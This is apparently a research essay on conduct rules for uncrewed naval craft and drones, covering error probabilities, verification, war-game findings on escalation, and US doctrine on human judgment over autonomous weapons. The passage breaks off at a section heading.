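Shooting second does not solve the problem of mistakes, because a boat that is programmed never to fire first may still do so if it wrongly senses an attack. Suppose this happens in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, and that each encounter is independent of the others. The chance of at least one mistaken shot in *n* encounters is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If an autonomous boat has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake in each encounter, the chance of at least one mistake is 63% over 1,000 encounters and passes 50% after 693. To keep that chance below 1% over 1,000 encounters, the boat could make a mistake no more than about once in 100,000 encounters. A navy would struggle to demonstrate this rate in sea trials, especially since crises are rare and rivals' warships are not available for testing.

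The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts in two years, or about 90 a year. If an autonomous system made a mistake in one of every 1,000 such encounters, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 9% a year. Fleets of uncrewed boats could meet far more often. Their errors might not be independent, because boats with the same software may all misread the same unusual signal. Mistakes might then happen on fewer days, but several boats might fire on the same day.

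Military sensors have made such mistakes before. Leys recounts that an American early-warning system in the 1950s mistook a flock of geese for a Soviet missile launch. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries three times mistook American or British jets for hostile targets. A Pentagon advisory board found that the Patriot system was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

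A rival or third party could also deliberately cause a mistake. Leys imagines Hamas placing a targeting radar on a school to provoke an attack by Israel's Harpy, a drone that searches for radars and dives into them. A shoot-second posture offers some protection, because a radar signal alone would no longer justify firing. Anyone trying to provoke the drone would have to fake an attack, which should be harder.

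If both navies have adopted the posture, one mistake can start an exchange of fire. One boat fires in response to an attack that never happened, and the other fires back as promised. Both boats would then have recorded the other side as shooting first, so each navy could blame the other without lying.

An honest belief that it was under attack does not legally excuse the first navy, because the International Court of Justice treats the need for self-defence as an objective question. Leys cites the American cruiser Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after relying on reports from its Aegis system. He thinks a state should expect to be held responsible if its autonomous weapon makes a similar mistake. He also discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof under which the state would pay compensation without accepting moral blame. This could make it easier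 for both governments to stop after one exchange of fire.

### Withdraw, warn or accept the loss

An uncrewed boat can accept the first hit before it fires, which few captains would choose to do with their own ships. Leys would require this of swarms, groups of craft that coordinate with each other and can keep working after losing a few members. In his example, a missile battery's radar locks onto a swarm of drones patrolling a disputed border. The swarm calculates that a missile would destroy 5 to 10% of the drones. The drones may take evasive action, but may not fire at the missile or its launcher until the missile has exploded.

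Waiting for damage before firing would greatly reduce mistaken shots. Suppose the swarm fires only if its sensors report an attack and a separate check confirms that it has lost a drone. If each check is wrong once in 1,000 encounters and their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in a million. The chance of a mistaken shot over 1,000 encounters falls from 63% with one check to about 0.1% with both. In practice the errors would overlap somewhat, for instance if a drone's battery exploded while a foreign aircraft was passing. Even so, the delay gives people more time to intervene, and the swarm can match its response to the actual damage.

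Leys makes an exception when an attack threatens human life, so a swarm could fire first to protect a town. The exception is reasonable but could become very broad, because navies plan to use many uncrewed craft alongside crewed ships and aircraft. An uncrewed boat escorting a frigate could treat almost any threat as a threat to the frigate's crew, and the false-alarm problem would return. But his ban on firing at an incoming missile looks too strict when nobody is near the missile. A code could let uncrewed craft shoot down missiles but not fire at the people who launched them until a missile has hit.

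An autonomous boat that detects a radar lock could turn away, transmit a warning that it will fire if hit, and call its operator, because withdrawing is better than losing the boat. But a rival that learned of this rule could clear a disputed area by locking its radars onto the boats there. The boats' navy would then have to decide whether staying in the area was worth the risk of a shot. If the navy explained the warning in advance, captains would at least not mistake it for the start of an attack.

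A single expensive vessel cannot survive a missile strike as a swarm can, and even a swarm's owner would not accept losses indefinitely. If a rival shot down one drone every week, holding fire would begin to look like permission. The owner could protest and demand compensation after each loss, but it would probably need to reserve the right to respond later, with its government rather than its drones making that decision.

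The rules also have to change when a war begins or ends, and a boat without a radio link may not receive the news. Leys proposes using very low frequency radio, which carries little information but could be enough to signal to a submerged craft whether its country is at war. If the craft receives no signal for a set period, say 72 hours, it would return to its peacetime setting and fire only in self-defence. An enemy could exploit this by jamming the signal for three days. Leys accepts that risk because a craft that wrongly holds its fire is less likely to start or restart a war than one that wrongly fires. Commanders planning to use autonomous weapons where China has cut their communications would find the risk much harder to accept.

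Leys also wants a craft to transmit its sensor data and a record of its decision before it fires, because a drone like the Harpy destroys the evidence when it hits the target. The data could help the craft's owner find a fault or show that somebody had faked an attack, although the rival would still need a reason to believe the data.

In peacetime, a navy can avoid many of these difficulties by keeping its autonomous systems unarmed. The Belfer Center expects that during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, American leaders would limit autonomous weapons to tasks such as gathering intelligence or laying smart mines, because a small miscalculation could lead to a much larger conflict. Smart mines are weapons, so even under this approach some machines would decide when to fire. Leaving a patrol boat unarmed prevents it from shooting anyone by mistake but makes it unable to stop a foreign crew from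 seizing it, as Chinese sailors did with the American glider.

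## Could a state check that others keep the rules?

When a navy promises that its autonomous boats will not fire first, other navies cannot read the boats' software to check. This is a serious obstacle for arms control, because inspectors would have to examine a weapon's code to enforce a limit on its autonomy. In their 2021 CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre argue that rules of the road partly avoid this problem. Other navies can watch what a boat does even if they cannot see its code, so a rule about conduct is easier to check than a limit on autonomy.

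They add that whether a state can check compliance depends on how the rules are written. An officer with radar can easily check whether a boat turned to starboard before coming within 2 nautical miles, but two honest officers can watch the same approach and disagree about whether it was cautious.

Rules on encounters apply when two craft are close together, so the navy most affected by a breach usually has a ship or sensor nearby. By contrast, a state may need access to its rival's bases to check that the rival is keeping to a limit on missiles.

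### What other navies can see

Shugart wants agreements on uncrewed craft to concentrate on matters that the other side can verify. Washington and Beijing trust each other so little that a rule nobody can check may only make them suspect violations, real or imagined. He thinks another navy could probably verify:

- whether some craft are armed, and with what, by looking at them;
- where a visible craft is and how it is moving;
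- how it behaves in routine encounters;
- its markings and lights;
- what it broadcasts, by comparing the broadcast with other sensors.

He thinks it could not readily verify:

- whether a craft is autonomous or under remote control;
- its rules of engagement for emergencies;
- how its government would react if somebody damaged, detained or destroyed it;
- whether a state or a commercial contractor is operating it;
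- which state owns or controls it;
- how many uncrewed craft are in an area, since some are small and hard to detect;
- whether it carries nuclear weapons.

It is hard to check whether a person is steering a boat, because the boat can make the same turn with or without an operator. A radio link to shore shows only that somebody could be steering. A captain could call the boat and ask an unexpected question, but this test is unreliable because software can now answer many such questions, and a real operator may be slow to reply or have orders to stay silent.

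Rules of engagement are even harder to check, because another navy may have to threaten or attack the boat to discover them. Suppose a boat is programmed to fire on any warship that comes within 200 metres. If no warship has come that close, the boat's record is identical to that of a boat that fires only when fired upon. Other states must therefore either trust the owner's claim that the boat won't fire first or test it and risk starting a fight.

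Ownership is uncertain because manufacturers sell the same model to several countries and navies hire contractors. Shugart gives the example of the company Saildrone, whose uncrewed boats have worked under contract for the US Navy in the Persian Gulf. If an unmarked boat rams a coastguard cutter, investigators may be able to identify the manufacturer but not the buyer. A code could require every craft to carry a flag and a registered number. A government that wanted to deny responsibility would leave these markings off, but other navies could then treat their absence as a breach.

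Shugart acknowledges that his proposed nuclear ban would be hard to verify. One expert he interviewed also warned that it might conflict with a Pentagon policy against discussing whether particular ships carry nuclear weapons. But Horowitz and Scharre argue that a state may accept limits on automation in its nuclear forces without being able to check its rivals, if it wants those limits for its own reasons. A navy that does not want nuclear weapons on uncrewed boats might also accept Shugart's ban without being able to check that others keep it.

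Shugart's first list is of little use under water, because a submerged vehicle shows no lights and other navies may not know it is there. A code for these vehicles would have to rely much more on trust.

### How much does a clean record prove?

Inspectors can keep an inventory of missiles and raw materials. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues, 2020) explains that intangible technologies usually need something closer to risk assessment and statistically meaningful spot checks. They were writing about AI that helps commanders make decisions, but each encounter at sea can serve as a spot check on a boat's conduct.

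Suppose a boat breaks a rule with probability *p* in each encounter, independently of the others. The chance that a rival sees no breach in *n* encounters is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the boat breaks the rule in 3% of encounters, the chance of 100 clean encounters is about 5%. A rival that has seen 100 clean encounters therefore has fairly good evidence that the boat breaks the rule less than 3% of the time. After 1,000, the figure is 0.3%.

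That evidence is useful for a steering rule but much less useful for a firing rule, where even rare mistakes matter. A navy would need to observe about 300,000 encounters without a mistaken shot to be equally confident that a rival's boat fires by mistake in fewer than one in 100,000 encounters.

The sample is also skewed. Most encounters happen on quiet days, when the boat's owner knows that somebody is watching, so they show little about how the boat would behave in a crisis. The count also has to restart whenever the owner changes the software, and the rival may not know about the change. A code could require each navy to announce major updates, but the other side would have trouble checking that too.

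### Lights, paint and radio signals

Horowitz and Scharre suggest using paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts to show a system's degree of autonomy. Pilots already send a similar signal when they tip a wing to show another aircraft the missiles underneath. That signal is credible because the other pilot can see the missiles. A light that means "a person is steering" is less credible because it can be switched on when nobody is steering.

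Whether a navy has reason to be honest depends largely on its chance of being caught. Suppose it gains *b* from a false signal that nobody discovers and loses *k* if somebody does. If the probability of discovery is *r*, honesty pays when

*r* > *b* / (*b* + *k*)

If the navy would lose nine times as much from exposure as it could gain by cheating, a discovery risk above 10% is enough to deter it. Broadcasting a false position near a foreign warship carries a much higher risk. For the lamp, the risk of discovery is close to zero, so even a heavy penalty would do little.

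A navy might, for example, falsely claim that a person was steering a boat so that other captains would hesitate to jam it, or that the boat was autonomous so that they would keep clear. Honest signals are risky too, since a lamp showing that nobody is in control helps a rival identify which boats might be easiest to seize.

Even an honest navy would struggle to decide what the lamp should mean. A boat may steer itself while an officer ashore controls its gun, share one operator with five other boats, or change modes when its link fails. Horowitz and Scharre call "levels of autonomy" a murky concept, especially for systems with several modes. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) suggests that governments could discuss how to define autonomy early in confidence-building talks.

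Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal that people trust but misunderstand can be at least as dangerous as no signal. Suppose one navy uses a blue lamp to show that software is steering a ship. A foreign captain sees the lamp, assumes that software controls everything aboard and will follow the collision rules, and crosses half a mile ahead of the ship. But an officer ashore controls the gun and takes the crossing for an attack. Without the lamp, the captain would have stayed 2 miles away. Horowitz and Scharre point out that operators have sometimes caused accidents by misunderstanding their own automated systems, and a foreign captain knows much less than an operator.

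A boat would probably do better to signal what another captain needs to know, such as whether it can give way and whether it is receiving radio calls. Under the COLREGs, a vessel that cannot manoeuvre properly already does this by showing two red lights. Other captains can also check such signals by calling the boat or watching whether it turns.

Horowitz and Scharre also suggest that states could give certain types of craft a known role, much as only some aircraft can carry nuclear weapons. For example, a navy could use one class of boat only for unarmed patrols. Observers could look for a gun mount, but they might miss a launcher inside the hull.

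### False positions and deliberate tests

Many ships broadcast their identity, position and course over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and aircraft have a similar system called ADS-B. The owner controls the equipment and can switch it off or make it transmit a false position. Another navy can discover the deception by comparing the broadcast with its own radar, but only within range. For a surface radar *h*₁ metres above the water and a target *h*₂ metres high, the horizon in nautical miles is roughly

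*d* = 2.2(√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

A radar 25 metres up on a frigate can detect a boat 4 metres high at no more than about 15 miles. The navy would need an aircraft, a satellite or another ship to detect the boat farther away.

Suppose a boat broadcasts that it is a mile outside a closed area while a frigate's radar shows it a mile inside. The frigate's captain knows the broadcast is wrong, but not why. The owner may be cheating, the navigation equipment may have failed, or somebody else may have imitated the boat. If the owner denies everything, other governments have to decide whether to believe the frigate's recording.

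Checking a rule can also give a navy an excuse to provoke an uncrewed boat and gather what Shugart calls "stimulative intelligence" from its response. The response reveals an autonomous boat's programming, or the training and doctrine of a remotely piloted boat's operators.

A code can reduce this problem by setting a limit without fixing the exact response. Suppose the code requires a boat to turn before a foreign ship comes within 2 miles, and the boat's software picks a random distance between 2 and 3 miles each time. A rival can still see whether the boat obeys the rule but cannot predict exactly where it will turn next. The code could also discourage staged tests by treating repeated close approaches as a breach, since routine encounters already give navies a fair amount to check.

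### What happened in a collision?

Other craft can record a collision, but their recordings may not show why it happened. A boat's own log could include what its sensors detected, which orders it received from shore, and why its software made a particular turn. In the reef collision, the eastbound boat's log could have shown whether anyone ordered it to turn across the other boat's path.

A navy would be reluctant to hand over a complete log because the log would show how far away the boat can detect a ship, and perhaps what the boat was secretly watching. The navy could instead release only the boat's positions, orders and signals from the ten minutes before the collision, but the other navy would then wonder whether somebody had edited the file.

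Engineers could make edits to the boat's log easier to detect with a hash, a short code calculated from a file. If anybody changes the file, its hash almost certainly changes. The boat could broadcast a hash of its latest log entries every minute, and nearby craft could store it. After a collision, the owner would release the relevant entries, and the other navy would recalculate the hash and compare it with the stored one. The owner would need to keep a separate log without the secret sensor data, because the other navy needs every entry that went into the hash.

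A matching hash would show that nobody had changed those entries since the broadcast, though a dishonest navy could still have programmed the boat to record false information. It would have to plan the deception before it knew how the encounter would end.

Navies could also exchange reports on accidents and near-misses, a subject Shugart raises in his study. A report might give the time and place, the signals each craft sent, whether a person was in control, and what the owner changed afterwards. The last item is especially useful because the other navy can check it. If a navy reports that its boats no longer turn to port when they meet another vessel head-on, its rival can watch how they behave at sea. Near-misses should be more common than collisions, so reports on them could reveal a fault before it causes a collision.

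Officers may not want to report a near-miss that nobody else noticed. They may also fear that a foreign government will use the report to claim compensation. A clause stating that a report is not an admission of liability would help with the second problem, but probably not the first.

### Openness about testing

A navy could also reassure its rivals by explaining how it tests a boat before sending it to sea. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that states publish details of the process without revealing what a system can do. As a precedent, they cite the United States, which encourages other countries to review the legality of new weapons but does not share its reviews of particular weapons. They also propose common international standards for testing, but they concede that nobody could enforce or verify them.

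Such openness might discourage navies from skimping on tests. Horowitz and Scharre worry that each side will rush systems into service because it expects the other to do so first. Evidence that a rival tests carefully weakens that reason for rushing. However, a government can easily promise careful testing and then secretly break the promise.

The main objection to sharing advice on testing is that it could help a rival build better weapons. Horowitz and Scharre reply that a state can describe its procedures without revealing technical details. They also point out that a rival's unreliable weapons are dangerous too, so a government has to decide which danger is worse. The choice seems easier for navigation than for targeting. Helping a rival's boat avoid collisions reliably makes it safer for everyone around it, but helping it identify warships more accurately may make it more dangerous to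 the navy that gave the advice.

Shoker and colleagues propose that governments share test results as well as procedures. They mainly discuss language models, which developers examine through scored tests and "red teaming", in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Sharing the findings can show other governments what a system does without revealing much about how its engineers built it. Governments could also observe a system's behaviour together in private joint exercises. Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that these methods give only a partial view of what a model can do.

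They also argue that disclosing a fault in advance could make a later explanation more credible. If a navy has already warned that its boats sometimes mistake heavy rain for an approaching ship, other governments may believe that a sudden turn in a storm was a malfunction. But the disclosure might help an enemy trigger the fault, or give a dishonest government an excuse to use later. A navy could reduce the first risk by describing the sudden turn without saying what causes it, but the warning would then be weaker evidence.

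Testing one craft at a time also misses problems that appear only when several meet. CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025) examines this problem in the US armed forces, whose autonomous systems may interfere with one another. It recommends common simulation tools and standards for how systems behave around each other, which can lead engineers towards compatible designs even without direct coordination.

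Rival navies could adapt the idea by linking their simulators. Each would run its own software in private and send the other only its simulated boat's movements and signals. Two navies could have discovered this way that their escort boats would race each other to top speed, without either revealing its code. But a rival could also use the link to test a boat's reactions thousands of times without leaving port, so the navies would have to agree on the scenarios and limit the number of runs.

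### Chinese views on verification

China has a mixed record on verification. Shugart, citing Zhao's *China's Approach to Arms Control Verification* (2022), reports that China tends to think verification favours the stronger party and threatens China's security. Some Chinese experts believe that the United States misused verification to gain access to Soviet society. China also prefers multilateral to bilateral verification.

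China and the United States also disagree about whether trust or verification should come first. Western governments usually see confidence-building measures as a way to create trust, while China tends to see trust as a condition for cooperating on verification. If both sides insist on their preferred order, cooperation may never begin.

China's recent policy statements show the same caution about its nuclear forces. The State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) argues that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and promote mutual trust, and that openness about intentions and policies is the most useful kind at present. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* says this may disappoint readers who wanted more detail about the arsenal, but that an end to China's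 secrecy could signal a move away from its defensive nuclear posture.

Yet China accepts intrusive inspections in some fields. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, more than any other party, according to the State Council Information Office. China also supports a binding protocol with verification for biological weapons. These are multilateral regimes, which fits the preference Shugart describes. The white paper's section on military AI calls for human control of weapons but doesn't mention verification.

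*China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) concludes that past progress came when Chinese leaders believed other nuclear powers were moving towards China's ideas about security cooperation. If so, Beijing might be more receptive to checks developed through CUES than to an American inspection plan. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* suggests that a larger arsenal could also make China more open to reducing nuclear risks, though it does not expect a breakthrough soon.

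Most of this evidence concerns nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and Chinese officials may think differently about patrol boats. Other states can watch a boat from outside without sending inspectors to China or seeing Chinese code. This would not necessarily favour the United States, because China can use shore radars and large numbers of coastguard ships near its own coast. Sharing logs or linking simulators would be harder for China to accept, because both require it to give information to a rival.

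## Would the rules hold in a crisis?

Good conduct on quiet days is weak evidence of what would happen in a crisis. Researchers have looked for better evidence in war games, in which people with relevant experience work through an imagined crisis. Most of these games are about drones in general, but one tested Shugart's proposed rules.

### The South China Sea exercise

CNAS ran the exercise with the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. The scenario is set in 2030, when China is holding live-fire drills around the Spratly Islands. The United States has sent a carrier strike group to support the Philippines, and both sides have crowded the sea and air with uncrewed craft. Founders Pledge, whose representative took part, said the scenario seemed realistic and close to war.

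The workshop brought together current and former senior US officials and military officers, diplomats, academics and AI experts, some from leading companies. Jacquelyn Schneider of Hoover divided them into groups to imagine how the crisis would unfold if different rules were already in force. The options ranged from a unilateral US declaration to an extensive agreement with China.

The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused to, or agreed and then ignored them. Shugart told Breaking Defense that a public declaration would put pressure on Beijing to moderate its behaviour. American craft would also not add to the confusion, so there would be fewer accidents than if both sides behaved recklessly, though Chinese craft could still cause some.

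This reasoning works well for steering rules. If American boats always turn to starboard, a Chinese captain can plan around them, whatever his own boats do. The reasoning is weaker for a rule against firing first, because a rival that ignores the rule may sink a boat that follows it. One-sided adoption therefore suits rules that put a state at little disadvantage when the other side ignores them.

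The exercise also suggested that one or both governments might drop the rules in a full-blown crisis. Shugart attributes this to the usefulness of uncrewed craft as a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, the series of increasingly serious steps between a quarrel and a war. A government that wants to show it will not back down could ram or disable a rival's uncrewed boat, which is serious but kills nobody. If it obeys a code that forbids this, it must either do nothing or do something that endangers sailors, so breaking the code might be its safest option.

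Shugart's opt-out clause would let a government suspend most of the rules openly instead of breaking them. But a suspension announced during a crisis could look like preparation for an attack. He still thinks the rules are worth having, because in normal times they could prevent an incident that would start a crisis.

An exercise like this can expose flaws in a draft, and Founders Pledge says it found several areas for improvement. But the exercise can't show how likely any outcome is. The groups differed in their members as well as their rules, so one group may have been calmer because it had calmer people in it. Founders Pledge's list of participants mentions no Chinese officials or officers, although some of those present had recently held unofficial talks with Chinese counterparts. The findings about Beijing's behaviour are therefore largely informed American guesses.

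The organisers were also testing their own proposals. This is a reason to be more sceptical of the finding that the rules are worth adopting than of the finding that the rules might fail, which they had no reason to want.

### Would leaders go to war over a drone?

The half-rung argument assumes that leaders react less strongly to losing a machine than to losing a crew. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) calls this "remote-controlled restraint" and tests it with seven small war games that differed in only one detail.

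Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. In each game, a US ally called Dakastan has a territorial dispute with its neighbour Katunia. Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage falls on Katunian soil. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend to a senior commander how to respond.

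| | Teams that lost a drone (4) | Teams that lost a crew (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned to recover wreckage or remains by force | 1, if it was easy | 2 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Worried about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

The teams that had lost a drone joked about it, and one proposed sending Katunia a bill. "We are not going to war over a Predator," an army officer said. They still wanted to discourage further attacks, so they combined diplomatic protests with measures such as a show of force or a higher state of alert. On a team that had lost a crew, a colonel said, "the gloves are off". The teams that had lost a crew still tried to limit the damage, and one chose to hit a single missile site.

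Lin-Greenberg accepts that seven games are too few for statistical inference, but luck alone doesn't explain such a clean split very well. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whether or not the aircraft was crewed, the chance of picking exactly those three at random to get the crewed version is 1 in 35, or about 3%.

He also surveyed 158 US military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they wanted a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of an uncrewed one, even when the pilot had been rescued. Officers therefore seem to treat an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious in itself, and not only because of any deaths.

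Participants in these studies only advised on a response, while American presidents, who had to decide on one, have sometimes held back even after losing a crew. In October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without permission from Moscow. President Kennedy did not strike back, though he said he would bomb the missile sites if they fired on more planes. In 1969, North Korea shot down a reconnaissance plane, killing 31 Americans. The United States mobilised massive forces but did not bomb North Korea. The games may therefore exaggerate how much difference a crew makes.

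Two incidents on the Turkish border in 2015 fit the theory better. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The two cases are close in time and involve the same governments, but Russia may also have reacted more strongly to the second because it came so soon after the first.

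### Iran and the Global Hawk

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone. Relations between the two countries had been getting worse since President Trump withdrew from the agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. The drone was too expensive to be considered disposable. It cost about $130 million, compared with roughly $4 million for a Predator.

Trump prepared to bomb Iran but called off the strikes, writing on Twitter that they would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. "We had nobody in the drone," he said, adding that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". The United States responded with a cyberattack instead. The World's *Ladder theory* (2022) concludes that, because the aircraft was a drone, the incident did not start a wider war.

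Trump's explanation supports that conclusion, but he may have had other reasons to avoid a war, and leaders' public explanations are not always complete. The protection was also thin, since the strikes were ready and a president who cared more about the price of the aircraft, or about appearing weak, might have let them go ahead.

The 2019 case mainly shows that a leader who wants to avoid a war can justify restraint by pointing out that no crew was aboard. We can learn little from it about rules of the road, because Washington and Tehran disagreed about whether the drone had been in Iranian airspace.

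### Do cheap losses invite attacks?

If leaders rarely retaliate for a lost drone, their rivals have less reason to leave drones alone. In another game that Lin-Greenberg ran, players were more willing to shoot down drones. Russian pilots have harassed American Reapers over both Syria and the Black Sea, according to Breaking Defense. Space Daily quotes Lin-Greenberg as saying that governments are more willing to use drones during disputes and less likely to retaliate when a rival shoots them down.

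UNIDIR's *Armed UAV in Conflict Escalation and Inter-State Crisis* (2023) warns that a government may use force more readily with armed drones because it thinks they make the operation less risky. The government under attack may consider the strike just as serious, because a missile from a drone kills as many people as one from a jet. Using a drone instead of a crewed aircraft makes an incident less escalatory only when the drone is the target.

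Shugart calls the overall effect a stability-instability paradox, a term that strategists first used for nuclear weapons. Drones could make clashes more common and also make each clash less likely to lead to war. Whether this is a good trade depends on the numbers. Suppose that without drones, a rival would shoot down one crewed aircraft in a decade, with a 30% chance of starting a war. Suppose also that each drone shootdown has only a 5% chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* drone shootdowns starts a war is

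1 − 0.95ⁿ

This comes to 23% for five shootdowns and 30% for seven. Beyond seven, drones make war more likely, even though each loss is one-sixth as dangerous. The percentages are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Studies of how leaders respond to a single shootdown cannot settle whether drones make war less likely, because that also depends on how many shootdowns there are.

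The shootdowns would probably not be independent either. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if losses mount, especially for a state with a small fleet. After losing a drone, one team of his players threatened to use force after the next attack and planned to send fighter jets with future drone flights. This response was mild at the time, but it would have put pilots next to the target in the next incident and made backing down harder.

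Other games have found a similar delay. In CSIS's *Shadow Risk*, teams playing the United States faced a Chinese campaign of pressure short of war. All of them put off responding to the immediate crisis and chose long-term measures, such as selling more arms abroad. They were then statistically more likely to escalate in later rounds. These games suggest that a government can tolerate small provocations for a while, then react strongly to one that is no worse than the rest, though the games were not specifically about drones.

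A code could help here by giving a government a way to demand an explanation and compensation right after the first loss, instead of saying nothing about the first five and bombing a missile site after the sixth.

### When software makes the next move

Lin-Greenberg's players had half an hour to discuss their response to the loss of a remotely piloted drone. Autonomous systems could act before anyone has such a discussion. In the earlier RAND war game, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

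The two results are compatible because they concern different moments in a crisis. After a drone goes down, people decide how to respond, and they can wait more easily because no crew has died. During an exchange between two armed autonomous boats, the software may make several moves before anyone ashore understands the first. If one of those moves kills a sailor on a nearby frigate, the crisis is no longer limited to the loss of uncrewed craft.

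Both studies predate most of the systems now entering service, and neither tested agreed rules. Wong and colleagues recommended more games covering additional scenarios at the operational and strategic levels.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes a larger game, in which 107 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China and researchers compared their choices with those of language models. A game of that size could test a code by giving many teams the same crisis and randomly assigning half of them a code that both sides had signed. Including Chinese players would be especially useful, as would running the crisis for several rounds, since the danger of small losses may appear only after the third or fourth.

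### States that want a confrontation

CNAS concludes that confidence-building measures help states coordinate when they want to avoid a conflict but do not stop a state that has decided to escalate. Such a state can break the rules or find another pretext for a fight. CNAS's main examples are the Black Sea collision and the fighting on the India-China border.

The second Gulf of Tonkin incident, in August 1964, shows that a false alarm may become a pretext for war. American sailors, tense and in bad weather, mistook false radar returns for an attack by North Vietnamese torpedo boats. The attack appears never to have happened, but the United States used it to justify going to war directly against North Vietnam. CNAS cites the incident as perhaps the best example of partly inadvertent escalation, while noting that the US defence secretary appears to have lied about it. A rule about keeping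 clear would not have helped, because there were no boats to avoid. A trusted channel between the two navies might have cast doubt on the report, but only if US leaders had been willing to listen.

Most governments in a standoff want to put pressure on a rival without fighting. The United States and China both have reasons to prefer this. Chinese military doctrine stresses "effective control" of a crisis, which includes avoiding an unintended war. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* counts avoiding inadvertent war among the few interests the two countries share, citing their agreement in November 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

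Clear rules can do some good with a government like this. It has to decide whether a particular act of harassment is worth openly breaking a rule, and its captains can no longer claim that they did not know the limit. But clear rules also help a government that wants to cause as much trouble as it can without breaking them.

### Can a broken rule make matters worse?

A rule can also make an incident more serious. If one navy jams another's boat after the two have promised not to jam each other, the victim can accuse its rival of bad faith as well as bad behaviour, and its own newspapers and politicians will probably do the same. CNAS warns that in a crisis, a government may treat a violation as a justification for escalating, so the agreement could leave both sides worse off.

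One breach can also damage the rest of an agreement. CNAS describes a cascade in which each side loses trust and stops cooperating on matters that were never in dispute. Some Indians now regard the border agreements with China as nearly meaningless because both armies regularly violate them. Even negotiating an agreement can reduce trust, for example if one side suspects the other's proposed rules are meant only to limit its patrols.

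This risk is a reason to write the code carefully, but not a strong reason to do without one. A government that has just lost a boat will be angry with or without a code, and it can usually find a legal principle to cite. A violation also does not have to end an agreement, since INCSEA survived repeated American complaints about Soviet breaches.

Rules that nobody can check, or that are too vague to apply, are the most dangerous in a crisis, because each government can accuse the other of cheating and believe it. An uncrewed craft could also break a rule without anyone ordering it to. A code could reduce the danger by requiring the victim to ask for an explanation before declaring a violation. It could also treat a breach caused by a software fault differently from one that was ordered, if the owner admits the fault quickly and corrects it.

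The code could also set out what a victim may do in response, for example by letting a navy suspend only the rule its rival had broken. If one side jammed a boat, the other could jam one too, but both would still have to avoid collisions and leave crewed ships alone. Such a clause would not restrain a government that wanted war, but it would give others a limited response to offer their critics at home, as the cyberattack on Iran did for Trump.

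## Can humans control systems in a fast encounter?

Many governments want a person to stay in charge of the use of force, but they disagree about what that person has to do. Some of what they ask for takes longer than a fast encounter lasts.

### What control and judgment mean

Human control is the principle that a person must be able to direct, supervise and stop a system's use of force. Campaigners against autonomous weapons usually ask for "meaningful" human control. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set out the idea in a 2016 briefing that the British campaign group Article 36 published for UN talks. The word "meaningful" excludes cases where a person takes part in an attack but controls very little of it, such as an operator who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on.

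*Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode 2025) reports that governments broadly agree that people should keep control over the use of force but have not settled how much is enough. Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, argues that they answer this question through the weapons they build and use.

The United States uses a different standard, which is human judgment. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve each shot. For example, a commander can exercise judgment by switching on a ship's defensive gun in one strait and leaving it off in another. Once switched on, the gun may select its own targets.

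The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" "a flexible term" because no single level of judgment suits every weapon. The Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, complained that the 2023 revision again left the phrase unexplained. Flexibility is useful because people have less time to give permission for a gun to shoot down missiles than for a patrol boat to act, but without a minimum, a navy can call almost any arrangement appropriate.

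The directive's wording may change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued for clearer definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

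*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes new targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April but did not publish. The doctrine describes an expected move from systems in which a person initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both statements may be accurate, because the official was describing present practice and the doctrine a future one.

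### One encounter, three kinds of control

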